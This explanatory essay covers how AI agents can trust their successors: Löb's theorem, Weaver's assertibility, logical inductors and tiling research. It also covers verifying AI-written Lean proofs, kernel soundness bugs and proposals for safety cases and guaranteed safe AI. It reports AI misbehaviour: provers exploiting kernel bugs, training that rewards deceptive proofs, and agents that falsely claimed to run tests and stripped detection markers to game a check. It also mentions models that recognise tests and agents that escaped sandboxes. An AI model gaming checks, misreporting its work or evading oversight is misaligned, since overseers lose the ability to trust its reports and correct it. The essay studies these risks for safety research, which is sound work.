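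The agent's limited knowledge causes a separate problem, which would remain even without Löb's theorem. PCUIC's rules define what counts as a derivation in PCUIC, so they can't be wrong about it. The agent's theory T, however, includes claims about a river. If T leaves out a tributary, it may prove Good(b) for an action b that floods the town, and then "if T proves Good(b), then Good(b)" is false. The agent also has to approve a successor whose theory it has never seen, because a successor that has measured the river for another year will have different axioms.

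A checker is also separate from the proofs it checks. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls a model of an agent dualistic if it places the agent outside its environment and lets the two interact only through fixed channels. Such models require the agent to be larger than its environment, and they rarely cover an agent's reasoning about itself. The agent at the dam runs on a computer that the river could flood, and its predictions have to include its own later decisions.

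Finally, people can correct a mistaken assumption about a proof checker. If the MetaCoq team's normalization axiom turned out to be false, Coq's users could repair the theory and recheck their libraries. But a parent agent that has given up control of the gates can't undo a flood by correcting the assumption that led to it.

### Grounds for trusting a theory

People who believe that Coq's terms normalize point to models of related theories, partial normalization proofs and decades of use. This is good evidence, but all of it comes from outside the system. The models and proofs rely on stronger theories, and decades of use support the normalization axiom only as past observations support a prediction. Werner's conjecture that terms normalize in a theory much like Lean's also seemed plausible until Abel and Coquand refuted it.

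Some philosophers of mathematics hold the implicit commitment thesis, which says that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to its reflection principle and needs no further evidence to trust the theory. Suppose a mathematician asserts every theorem of Peano arithmetic she comes across but, when asked whether Peano arithmetic might prove a falsehood, says that it might. Her answer fits badly with her practice, since she will assert the next theorem without hesitation. Feferman's description of reflection principles as expressions of trust in axioms one already has suggests the same view. The usual reason for accepting Peano arithmetic also supports the thesis. If the axioms are true of the whole numbers and the rules preserve truth, then every theorem is true, including those not yet proved.

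Opponents reply that people can accept a theory for reasons that don't justify its reflection principle. William Tait has argued that finitist mathematics, the modest kind of reasoning that Hilbert wanted to rely on, coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than Peano arithmetic. On Tait's account, a finitist can accept each theorem of this theory but not its reflection principle, which goes beyond finitist reasoning. If accepting a theory required accepting its reflection principle, nobody could coherently be a finitist. Walter Dean has used cases like this against the thesis. Opponents can also point out that the argument from true axioms uses a concept of truth for the whole language and induction on statements about truth. Peano arithmetic contains neither, so the commitment to reflection may come from accepting these additions.

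The opponents seem right that acceptance alone is not enough, since the finitist's position is coherent. But most people who use Peano arithmetic, or Coq, do believe that its theorems are true, and the thesis describes them well. Even for them, the thesis doesn't justify MetaCoq's normalization axiom. Reflection implies consistency, but a consistent theory need not normalize, so the axiom needs separate evidence.

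The thesis would not remove the agent's difficulty either. An agent that added the reflection principle for T could approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in the agent's own extended theory, as in the chain from T₅ to T₀.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, weakens what an agent concludes from a proof. He adds to a theory T a predicate □, where □φ means that φ is assertible, or in other words that a perfect rational justification for φ exists. The axioms include

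φ → □φ

but not the converse, □φ → φ. Weaver accepts that someone who has actually proved □φ may go on to assert φ. He distrusts the general implication because it vouches for all proofs at once, including proofs that use that very implication.

A sentence L that means "L is not assertible" shows what would go wrong.

1. If L holds, then L is not assertible, by what L means. But L is also assertible, by the axiom φ → □φ. So L is false.
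2. With the converse axiom, □L would imply L. Since L is false, L would not be assertible.
3. But that is what L means, so L would be true, which contradicts line 1.

Without the converse axiom, the argument stops after line 1. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, because "L is either assertible or not" would let the theory prove that a contradiction is assertible.

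One more axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. Call the resulting theory T□. By going through a proof line by line, T□ can show that each line is assertible, and it therefore proves the single sentence

for every φ, if T□ proves φ, then □φ

This covers all of T□, not just the original T, and has the form of a reflection principle with □φ in place of φ. T□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

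Weaver applies these theorems by giving the agent a rule that □φ permits any action φ would permit. The agent can then act on knowing that a proof exists, without seeing the proof. The rule also works in cases where a simpler rule, which accepts Pr(φ) in place of φ, would fail. Suppose the agent needs "for every n, φ(n)" but can prove only that each φ(n) has a proof, as Peano arithmetic can for the consistency of its own fragments. T□ can infer that each φ(n) is assertible, and then that the general statement is assertible too. Or suppose the agent has proved "φ or Pr(φ)" without knowing which is true. Both imply □φ, so the agent can act.

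Weaver proves that if all of T's axioms are true statements of arithmetic, T□ never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on. People who believe that T is sound therefore have good reason to give the agent this rule. T's consistency would not be enough, because if T is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, T□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

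The main drawback is that the agent never learns that its successor's conclusions are true. Its axioms would all hold even if every sentence were assertible, so there is no sentence, however absurd, that it can prove is not assertible. The agent acts on assertible sentences because its designers made it do so, relying on a proof about T□ carried out outside T□.

Delegation is also harder than acting on one piece of news. If the successor acts when it has proved □φ, the parent can conclude only □□φ, and each further handover adds another box. Weaver gives the agents an endless sequence of box counts, κ₁ for the first agent, κ₂ for the second and so on, with each κ one larger than the next. Every parent can then approve its successor, and all of them use the same theory. The equations don't create an inconsistency, even though natural numbers can't decrease forever, because any proof uses only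 finitely many of the equations, and natural numbers can satisfy those. Weaver suggests treating κ₁ as some unspecified very large number, and he assumes that his theorems carry over to the enlarged system. He doubted that the problem, as then posed, could be solved with ordinary natural numbers. Model polymorphism later kept ordinary natural numbers by changing what the parent has to prove.

### Not always knowing what one knows

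Löb's proof also needs property (c), which lets T infer Pr(Pr(φ)) from Pr(φ). The counterpart for knowledge is positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. The preprint *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) proposes dropping this principle and keeping the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true.

He argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. The most common logic of belief includes positive introspection, so Löb's theorem holds in it. It also assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, which corresponds to a theory proving its own consistency. By the same argument as for Gödel's theorem, the agent then does believe a contradiction.

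Ahrenbach's own logic replaces introspection with a weaker condition, which he calls reasonable belief. An agent may believe φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. He shows that Löb's theorem cannot be derived for such an agent's beliefs, and that his axioms exactly match a certain class of models.

However, a logic that blocks Löb's theorem can still be inconsistent if it allows self-reference. Let Kφ mean "the agent knows φ", and let s be the sentence "the agent does not know s".

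1. Ks → s, because whatever the agent knows is true.
2. Ks → ¬Ks, from line 1 and the meaning of s.
3. ¬Ks, from line 2.
4. s, from line 3 and the meaning of s.
5. Ks, because the agent knows every theorem.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The argument is a version of the paradox of the knower, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's models avoid the contradiction because their formal language can't express a sentence like s. But he insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow such sentences, and his own logic fails to meet that standard too.

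Dropping introspection would also be difficult for the agent at the dam. If its beliefs are the theorems of T, property (c) is a fact about T that T itself can prove, so the designers could remove it only by giving the agent some other kind of belief. Ahrenbach mentions the opposite choice of keeping introspection and giving up the axiom that knowledge is true. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents modest, because they trust the particular beliefs they have proved but have no general confidence in their beliefs. A consistent proof-based agent is already modest in this sense, and the Löbian obstacle follows from its modesty.

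### Confidence instead of proof

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues replace proof with probability. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day, while a slower process proves theorems. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

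This forces the prices to reflect patterns. Suppose a program produces a new theorem every day, but each takes years to prove. If the prices stayed low, a trader could keep buying shares and collect the profits as the proofs arrived. The price of each new theorem on the day it appears must therefore approach $1 as the sequence continues, long before that theorem is proved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work, compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

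A logical inductor comes to trust Peano arithmetic in the same way. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to Peano arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do as well on this test, but it would keep trusting inconsistent theories for a long time. A logical inductor learns to recognize inconsistent theories that an efficient program can list, even if their shortest contradictions are very long. However, its probability that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of any length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because neither answer is provable.

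For self-trust, one would like the following to hold, at least approximately:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

In words, the condition is that if the agent learned it would later be 99 percent sure of φ, it would be at least 99 percent sure now. Some sentences violate this condition. Let χ be "my later probability for χ will be below p". If the agent learned that its later probability for χ would be above p, it would know now that χ is false.

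Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by blurring the threshold. Let w be a number that is 0 if the later probability is at most p, rises steadily to 1 as that probability goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. Let [φ] be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. If E_now is the agent's present expectation, the theorem is

E_now([φ] × w) ≥ p × E_now(w)

with an error that vanishes as the days pass. Its probability for χ settles very close to p, where the blurred threshold no longer reveals which side it is on. For ordinary sentences the blurring makes little difference, and the theorem gives the agent what it wanted from reflection, in a weaker form. It covers everything the agent will come to believe, including conclusions for which it will have no proof.

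Some of the drawbacks matter a great deal for an agent that approves successors. The guarantees hold in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. Setting all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23 leaves it a logical inductor, so the definition guarantees nothing about the particular day on which the agent hands over the dam. In an endless chain of successors, it is also not enough for the errors to shrink toward zero, because their sum can still grow without limit, as it does for errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

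The theorem is also limited to the later beliefs of the same algorithm, whereas an agent may want to install a different one. And a logical inductor doesn't make decisions. To choose an action, an agent has to estimate the results of actions it won't end up taking, and the 2017 paper lists the quality of such estimates as an open question.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Critics with experience in program verification have argued that an AI system would never need to prove its own logic sound, because it could choose successors that are easy to verify. For example, the agent could divide the possible states of the river and the gates into finitely many regions. For each region, it could list every region that the system might enter next under the successor's control, even if the list also includes some that the system would never enter. If no path through the list leads to a flood,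 the successor is safe. A computer can check this exhaustively, and the proof doesn't involve what the successor can prove. The agent would have to reject some safe successors because they don't fit the method, but that seems a minor drawback.

This works if the parent can describe how its successor will control the gates. Defenders of the research accept such proofs but doubt that they extend to a successor that uses methods its parent doesn't understand to design successors of its own. In that case, the parent has to reason that the successor will reason correctly.

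Both sides agree that ordinary human thinking doesn't run into Löb's theorem, since people rarely write out proofs in a fixed system. The critics take this as a sign that safe reasoning can avoid the obstacle. The defenders answer with a thought experiment about a person whose brain runs as software and who tries to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes, without losing her values. They expect her either to end up with different values or to stop early, because careful but informal reasoning can't make her sure enough of each change. The worry is again that small risks add up over many rewrites. How serious it is depends on the number of changes and on whether later ones can repair earlier mistakes, and nobody has good estimates of either. For a system that makes ten changes under human supervision, the critics' view is more convincing.

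A newer proposal is to keep the learning method fixed and let only what it learns become more capable. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* suggested accepting this kind of "fixed meta level", which might make it easier to argue that the system will have desirable properties, and noted that current deep learning already has this form. The reply was that if people don't understand what a learning method produces, they can't rule out that the result contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the method converges to wouldn't help much either, because interesting systems take too long to converge. The commenter answered that good guarantees would have to show that any such agent was too limited to improve itself.

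The objection in the reply is strong. Unlike a fixed checker, which blocks everything that lacks a proof, a fixed learning method doesn't block anything by itself, so its designers would still need an argument about what it produces.

### Tiling without proofs

Demski still works on tiling, but he has lost interest in the Löbian version of the problem. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough and require solutions that look less suspicious. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than a safety condition for every action.

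In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximize expected utility according to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

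In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single step, with an action for every possible situation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. An agent that plans to rewrite itself so that it will open a gate at high water could do equally well by planning to open the gate at high water. So it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but the researchers find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance and never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. The Vingean principle requires that kind of trust.

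In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem for this version assumes that no such problems arise. Demski and colleagues themselves criticize this assumption, writing that their agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then try more limited assumptions and describe all their results as preliminary sketches.

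Using probability thus removes Löb's theorem from the problem, but the agent's self-trust still rests on something it has not established. Fairness can also fail in ordinary ways. For example, the operator of a second dam upstream might cooperate only with controllers whose code visibly prevents them from breaking an agreement. An agent that would have kept the agreement anyway would then gain by rewriting itself. A commenter on *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* discusses a possible counterexample to tiling. The commenter thinks ruling it out may require assuming that taking an action is correlated with the rest of the world in the same way as an earlier self-modification that forces the action. The commenter calls this a big assumption, though one of the kind that updateless decision theory probably needs.

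Others have started to work on the assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* argues that the theorem of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. It weakens one of their conditions so that an agent may violate it, as long as the average violation shrinks to zero as the agent learns. At the dam, this would still allow a single bad handover, which could flood the town. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) record Garrabrant's idea for improving the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate. Demski expected a proof to exist but did not seriously work it out for some time.

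Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who was still working on it, although *Tiling Agents*, an online list of posts on the subject, includes a small result that James Payor published in May 2025. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited theorem for agents based on logical inductors. The theorem covers only a fixed number of steps and compares the agent's choices only with rules whose actions the agent can work out in advance. Demski has since proposed a project to study when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other represents the progress of AI. MATS, a research training program, describes the project in its mentor profile *Abram Demski*.

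## Can present AI systems verify themselves or their successors this way?

Present AI systems can prove theorems about programs, including programs they have written themselves. As in Milawa, the search for a proof can be unverified because a simpler checker must accept the result. Here the checker is the kernel of Lean or Rocq, which the AI system did not build. The kernel checks a proof the same way however the system found it. But a proof about a program does not guarantee how the AI system that wrote the program, or a successor, will behave.

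### An AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes the largest example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof that follows a simplified version of his argument. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. According to a companion report, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

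The checks covered four things:

- Lean accepted the proof, including the 29,511 theorems on which the final one depends.
- A second kernel, nanoda, accepted it too. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently in the programming language Rust.
- The proof contains no "sorry" and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One of them makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, and the other two concern choice and quotients.
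- A program called comparator confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib.

If these programs work, Lean's rules allow a derivation of Mathlib's statement from the three axioms, and nobody has to read 13 million lines to know it. Most of Claude's definitions don't have to be right. Suppose Claude had defined modular forms, a central concept in Wiles's argument, in a way no mathematician would recognize. A proof that still reached the goal would be valid, because the goal involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. But anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem has to check that it means what its name suggests. Claude's agents usually reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones.

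Anthropic built the model and reported the result, so it is not a neutral source. But it has published the full proof, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community effort to formalize the theorem, told Anthropic that the proof makes no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics.

AI systems can also write proofs in Rocq. Stérin (2026) reported on experiments with Yannick Forster, a member of the MetaCoq team, in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*. An earlier Claude model proved 258 of the 260 Rocq lemmas in an existing proof about how long very small computer programs can run before they stop.

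### What must still be trusted

A proof about software says less than a reader may assume. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean without human help. The new version passed zlib's test suite, and the system proved this theorem about it:

if data is no larger than max, then decompress(compress(data, level), max) = data

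In other words, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't show that the library makes files smaller. It also doesn't cover files the compressor didn't produce, such as a damaged download or a file an attacker designed.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes testing a verified Lean version of zlib by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. The main result, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), was that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. Fuzzing also found two bugs outside the scope of the proofs. One let an input make the program unavailable, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every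 compiled Lean program uses.

People who rely on an AI-written proof therefore still have to trust several things:

- The statement. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may replace the question with an easier one and prove that instead. Comparator prevents this if a person supplies the original statement, but it can't tell whether the person stated the right thing.
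- The kernel, along with the libraries it uses. Lean now requires a recent version of its library for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to accept false results.
- The translation to machine code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a string, and the kernel's rules were not at fault. Lean's developers have since fixed a mismatch between that function's logical definition and the code that runs.
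- The hardware. Attackers can change bits in some memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells, and no theorem about Lean excludes this.

Davis and Myreen's verification of Milawa down to its machine code shortened this list but did not empty it.

### The record of kernel bugs

Kernels have a good but imperfect record by the standards of ordinary software. Critical bugs are found in Coq every year, and work on MetaCoq and Lean4Lean has exposed errors. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

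In 2026 people began to find such bugs in Lean much faster, often with the help of AI systems. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, list twelve changes under kernel soundness and robustness (Lean, 2026). Five fix soundness bugs, a sixth fixes a possible one, and most of the others add precautionary checks. Two of the five bugs could also mislead people who used comparator without a second kernel. A patch release on August 21 included more fixes to the kernel and runtime (Lean, 2026).

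The best-known of these bugs became public on July 25, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar, who built the reflection principle for HOL with Fallenstein, also helped write Candle. His company uses Candle, and the disproof was partly an advertisement for the company.

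skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. The bug concerned inductive types that contain themselves inside another type, as a tree may contain a list of smaller trees. To handle such a tree, the kernel creates a special version of the list type. Now suppose that instead of lists, the definition uses a type Box with two parameters, the second of which appears in none of Box's constructors. The special version of Box then leaves out whatever the user supplied for the second parameter, and the kernel never checked it. An ill-typed term in that position could lead to a proof of False.

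Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False on July 28, and Lean's developers published a fix an hour after his report. De Moura describes the bug as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory. Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types and had not yet verified that part.

The developers closed three more routes to a proof of False in September (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models. The table lists them with two of the July bugs, including one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026).

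| Date of fix | What went wrong | What would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | A certain kind of definition could contain variables that nothing had introduced | Comparator |
| July 28 | The kernel did not check some arguments in inductive types | An up-to-date version of nanoda |
| September 14 | The answer to an equality question depended on earlier questions | nanoda |
| September 14 | The kernel misclassified some types whose universe it could not determine | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
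| September 14 | A counter in the runtime overflowed, which corrupted memory | A kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |

The third bug involves the shortcut that led Carneiro to unique typing, in which the kernel treated s and u as equal once it had found both equal to t. Lean's rules make equality transitive, but the kernel's comparison procedure misses some equalities, so it might have failed to find s and u equal if it had compared them directly. A user could exploit this inconsistency to define an inductive type whose recursor had a type that did not match its reduction rule. Proving that every equality the procedure reports is correct would not have prevented this, because the proof would also have to cover the code that adds inductive types.

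These numbers mostly reflect how hard people and AI systems have started to look for bugs, and they don't show that Lean's kernel is much worse than Coq's. The September bugs require deliberately constructed input, and several of the others require a program that bypasses Lean's normal checks, so ordinary users would be very unlikely to trigger them by accident.

### When the prover searches for acceptance

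A mathematician who makes a mistake in a Lean proof usually gets an error message. The mistake could produce a false theorem only if it happened to trigger a bug in the kernel, which is improbable because the mathematician isn't looking for one. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept is more likely to find such a bug. If the theorem is false, or too hard for the system to prove legitimately, the only proof it can find may be one that exploits a bug.

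Training can make this worse. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful outputs and adjust it to produce more of them. Developers can use Lean for this because it grades proofs automatically. If the reward depends only on whether the kernel accepts a proof, a false proof that it accepts gets the same reward as a valid one, and training strengthens whatever behavior produced it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that this could teach models to deceive people as well as kernels. Its two authors support several AI safety proposals that depend on formal verification, and want developers to be careful about using Lean in training.

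Two coauthors disagree about how serious the immediate danger is, and have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written proof will pass comparator and still take experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to recognize as flawed. One expects this to happen, and notes that nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether its models found all their bugs on purpose or found some of them while cheating in training. The other expects more bugs too, but thinks Lean's tools for inspecting proofs would soon expose an exploit. The Collatz disproof supports the second view so far, since reviewers could tell that the proof was a cheat. But it also attracted attention because it claimed something few mathematicians believe. A false proof of a plausible lemma, buried in millions of lines, would attract much less attention.

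### What independent checkers add

de Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, describes the defenses that Lean's developers recommend. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, where it cannot alter trusted files, and exports it in a simple format. It then verifies that the solution proves the requested statement and uses only permitted axioms. The kernel checks the exported proof, and nanoda can check it again. De Moura argued in January 2026 that if several independent kernels accept a proof, the chance that a bug affects all of them is very low.

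If two checkers each accidentally let through one faulty proof in a million, and their bugs are unrelated, both will let through about one in a trillion. This calculation doesn't apply when someone searches for a faulty proof that both accept. Kumar's Collatz disproof passed Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting a different bug in each. The kernel failed to inspect part of the proof, and that part contained an expression that nanoda inspected but wrongly accepted. A third checker would have made the attack harder, but not a million times harder, because the attacker would have needed only one more bug and a way to exploit all three in one proof.

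Checkers may also share bugs. Lean4Lean inherited one from the code it copied, and nanoda accepted the false proof based on the fourth bug in the table. The official notes on the Collatz bug (Lean, 2026) therefore advise people who have to deal with malicious proofs to keep both Lean and nanoda up to date. Lean's kernel and nanoda were the two kernels that checked Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few weeks before Lean's developers fixed the fourth bug. Nothing suggests that Claude's proof exploits that bug, and a corrected kernel can recheck the proof.

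The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, lists 36 entries in languages from Rust to COBOL, though some are variants of the same program. The fastest needs about a minute of processor time to check Mathlib and the official kernel about 34 minutes, so running a second checker can take little extra processor time. The Arena also tests whether checkers reject 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean reject them all, but the tests cover only bugs that someone has thought to test for.

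A verified kernel would remove whole classes of bugs, including ones nobody has thought of. AI systems may help finish one, because proofs like Carneiro's are long and the systems have become good at writing them. Users would have to check such a proof with a kernel that the AI system could not have exploited, and make sure that the theorem covers everything the real kernel does.

### Theorems about neural networks

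An AI system that replaced its proof checker with a better one could prove the replacement correct or, as in Milawa, faithful to the original. But the checker is a small part of the system. The part that makes decisions is a neural network, which computes its output from its input using billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. A theorem about it comparable to MetaCoq's soundness theorem would have this form:

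for every input x, if the network returns y, then Good(x, y)

The typing rules of PCUIC define Good for MetaCoq's checker, but nobody has an acceptable formal definition of Good for a general-purpose assistant. Whether advice about a medicine is good depends on who receives it and what they do next, so a definition would have to describe people and their surroundings as well as text. The agent at the dam has a much simpler goal, and even its designers could leave out a tributary when formalizing it.

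The designers could avoid defining Good by proving that the new network always gives the same output as the old one. This claim is precise and may be useful when engineers compress a network to run on cheaper hardware. But it would be false for the most important successors, which are supposed to give better answers than their predecessors.

Size is a problem even when the property is simple. Many networks use the function max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network receives the water level h at the dam, between 4 and 6 meters, and computes how far to move a gate:

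a = max(0, h − 5)

b = max(0, 5 − h)

move = a + b

We want to prove that the gate never moves by more than 1. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, their sum is at most 2. To lower this bound to 1, we consider two cases. If h is at least 5, then b is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If h is below 5, then a is 0 and the sum is again at most 1.

In a larger network, each use of max can double the number of cases, so 300 uses could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verification programs find better bounds and avoid most of the splitting, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. They still verified several properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each of which uses max 300 times. For example, they showed that one network always advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching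 from the left.

Researchers have since verified much larger networks by proving less about them. An annual competition for verification programs has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The task was to prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture do not change the network's label for it. Such a proof covers only that picture and slight variations of it, and it doesn't show that the label is correct.

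Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. In 2024 they proved lower bounds on how often these networks answer correctly across all possible inputs, and found that knowing how a network computes its answer allowed shorter proofs. The proofs were feasible because "largest" has an exact definition and the networks are tiny. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and researchers understand only parts of how they work.

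### From proving to testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, was meant to require a proof for every change to itself. It runs an initial program while a second component searches for proofs in a theory that describes the machine's code, hardware and surroundings. The machine rewrites any part of itself, including the proof searcher, as soon as it has proved that

expected result of rewriting now > expected result of continuing to search

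If the machine keeps searching, it may find a better rewrite later. So if the theory is correct, the machine makes a change only when waiting for a better one would not be worthwhile.

A proof may be feasible when the change computes the same result faster, but the machine faces the Löbian obstacle when the new version's value depends on proofs that version has yet to find. The machine also needs a theory that predicts how its changes will affect the outside world, which is demanding even without Löb's theorem.

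In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a test. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system is a coding agent that uses a fixed language model and can edit the rest of its own program. Each round has four steps:

1. The system selects an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent examines its past failures and modifies its own code.
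3. The modified agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the modified agent still works, the system adds it to the archive with its score.

The best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. Nobody had to predict what the changes would do. If a change turns out to be bad, later rounds can start from an older version in the archive. An agent that controls a dam can't undo a mistake this way if it discovers the mistake during a flood.

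Testing failed in another of the team's experiments. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, so the researchers wrote code to detect these claims and rewarded agents for not making them. One agent improved its score by removing the markers that the detection code relied on. It exploited a gap between the test and what the researchers wanted, much as a false Lean proof exploits a gap between the kernel and Lean's rules. Lean's developers could fix the kernel by comparing it with those rules, but the researchers had no such rules for what counts as an honest agent.

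The companies that develop the largest AI systems also rely on testing when deciding whether to release a new model. They test whether it can help with dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks, and they try to provoke harmful behavior. Some of this work supports a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants.

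In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument for AI safety cases. Developers can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. The first argument stops working as models get more capable. The second depends on safeguards such as sandboxes, from which some AI agents have recently escaped. The third is closest to what a parent system needs to know about its successor, but it is the hardest to support with tests because a capable model might recognize a test and behave differently elsewhere.

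A safety case can include a proof as one piece of evidence, such as a theorem about the program that enforces a sandbox. The case also rests on claims about people, networks and circumstances, which reviewers have to judge.

### Proof as a gate

David Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs to play a much larger role. Under the name "guaranteed safe AI", they proposed in 2024 that developers build systems with three components:

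- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system's actions satisfy the specification according to the world model.

At the dam, a neural network could propose a plan for the gates along with a proof that the water will stay within the banks. The verifier would block any plan without a valid proof. Nobody would need to understand the network or prove anything about its weights, and the designers could replace it with a better one without a new safety argument. As in the design with a fixed checker, the verifier checks only finished proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

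Supporters argue that tests cover only the situations that someone has tried, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model. The main practical objection used to be that proofs took too much expert labor, but work in 2025 and 2026 has weakened it considerably. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), people who want Lean code can now have AI write it, and the proofs about zlib and Fermat's Last Theorem suggest that this holds for large projects too. However, these results concern the verifier's part of the plan and don't provide world models or safety specifications.

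Critics such as Andrew Dickson argue that the plan will fail at those two components. Proving a mathematical theorem requires no world model, and verifying a compression library requires only a description of how its program runs. A guarantee about a new drug or a political campaign would require a model of human bodies or societies, and nobody can build one accurate enough. If the model leaves out an important effect, the action can be dangerous even though the proof is valid. A powerful planner makes this more likely, since it may find plans that pass only because of an error in the model, just as a prover may find an error in a kernel.

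Supporters reply that a model can include uncertainty. A model of the dam could allow for any inflow up to some maximum instead of predicting a single value. They also recommend starting with narrow systems, such as power grids, where engineers already use models they trust.

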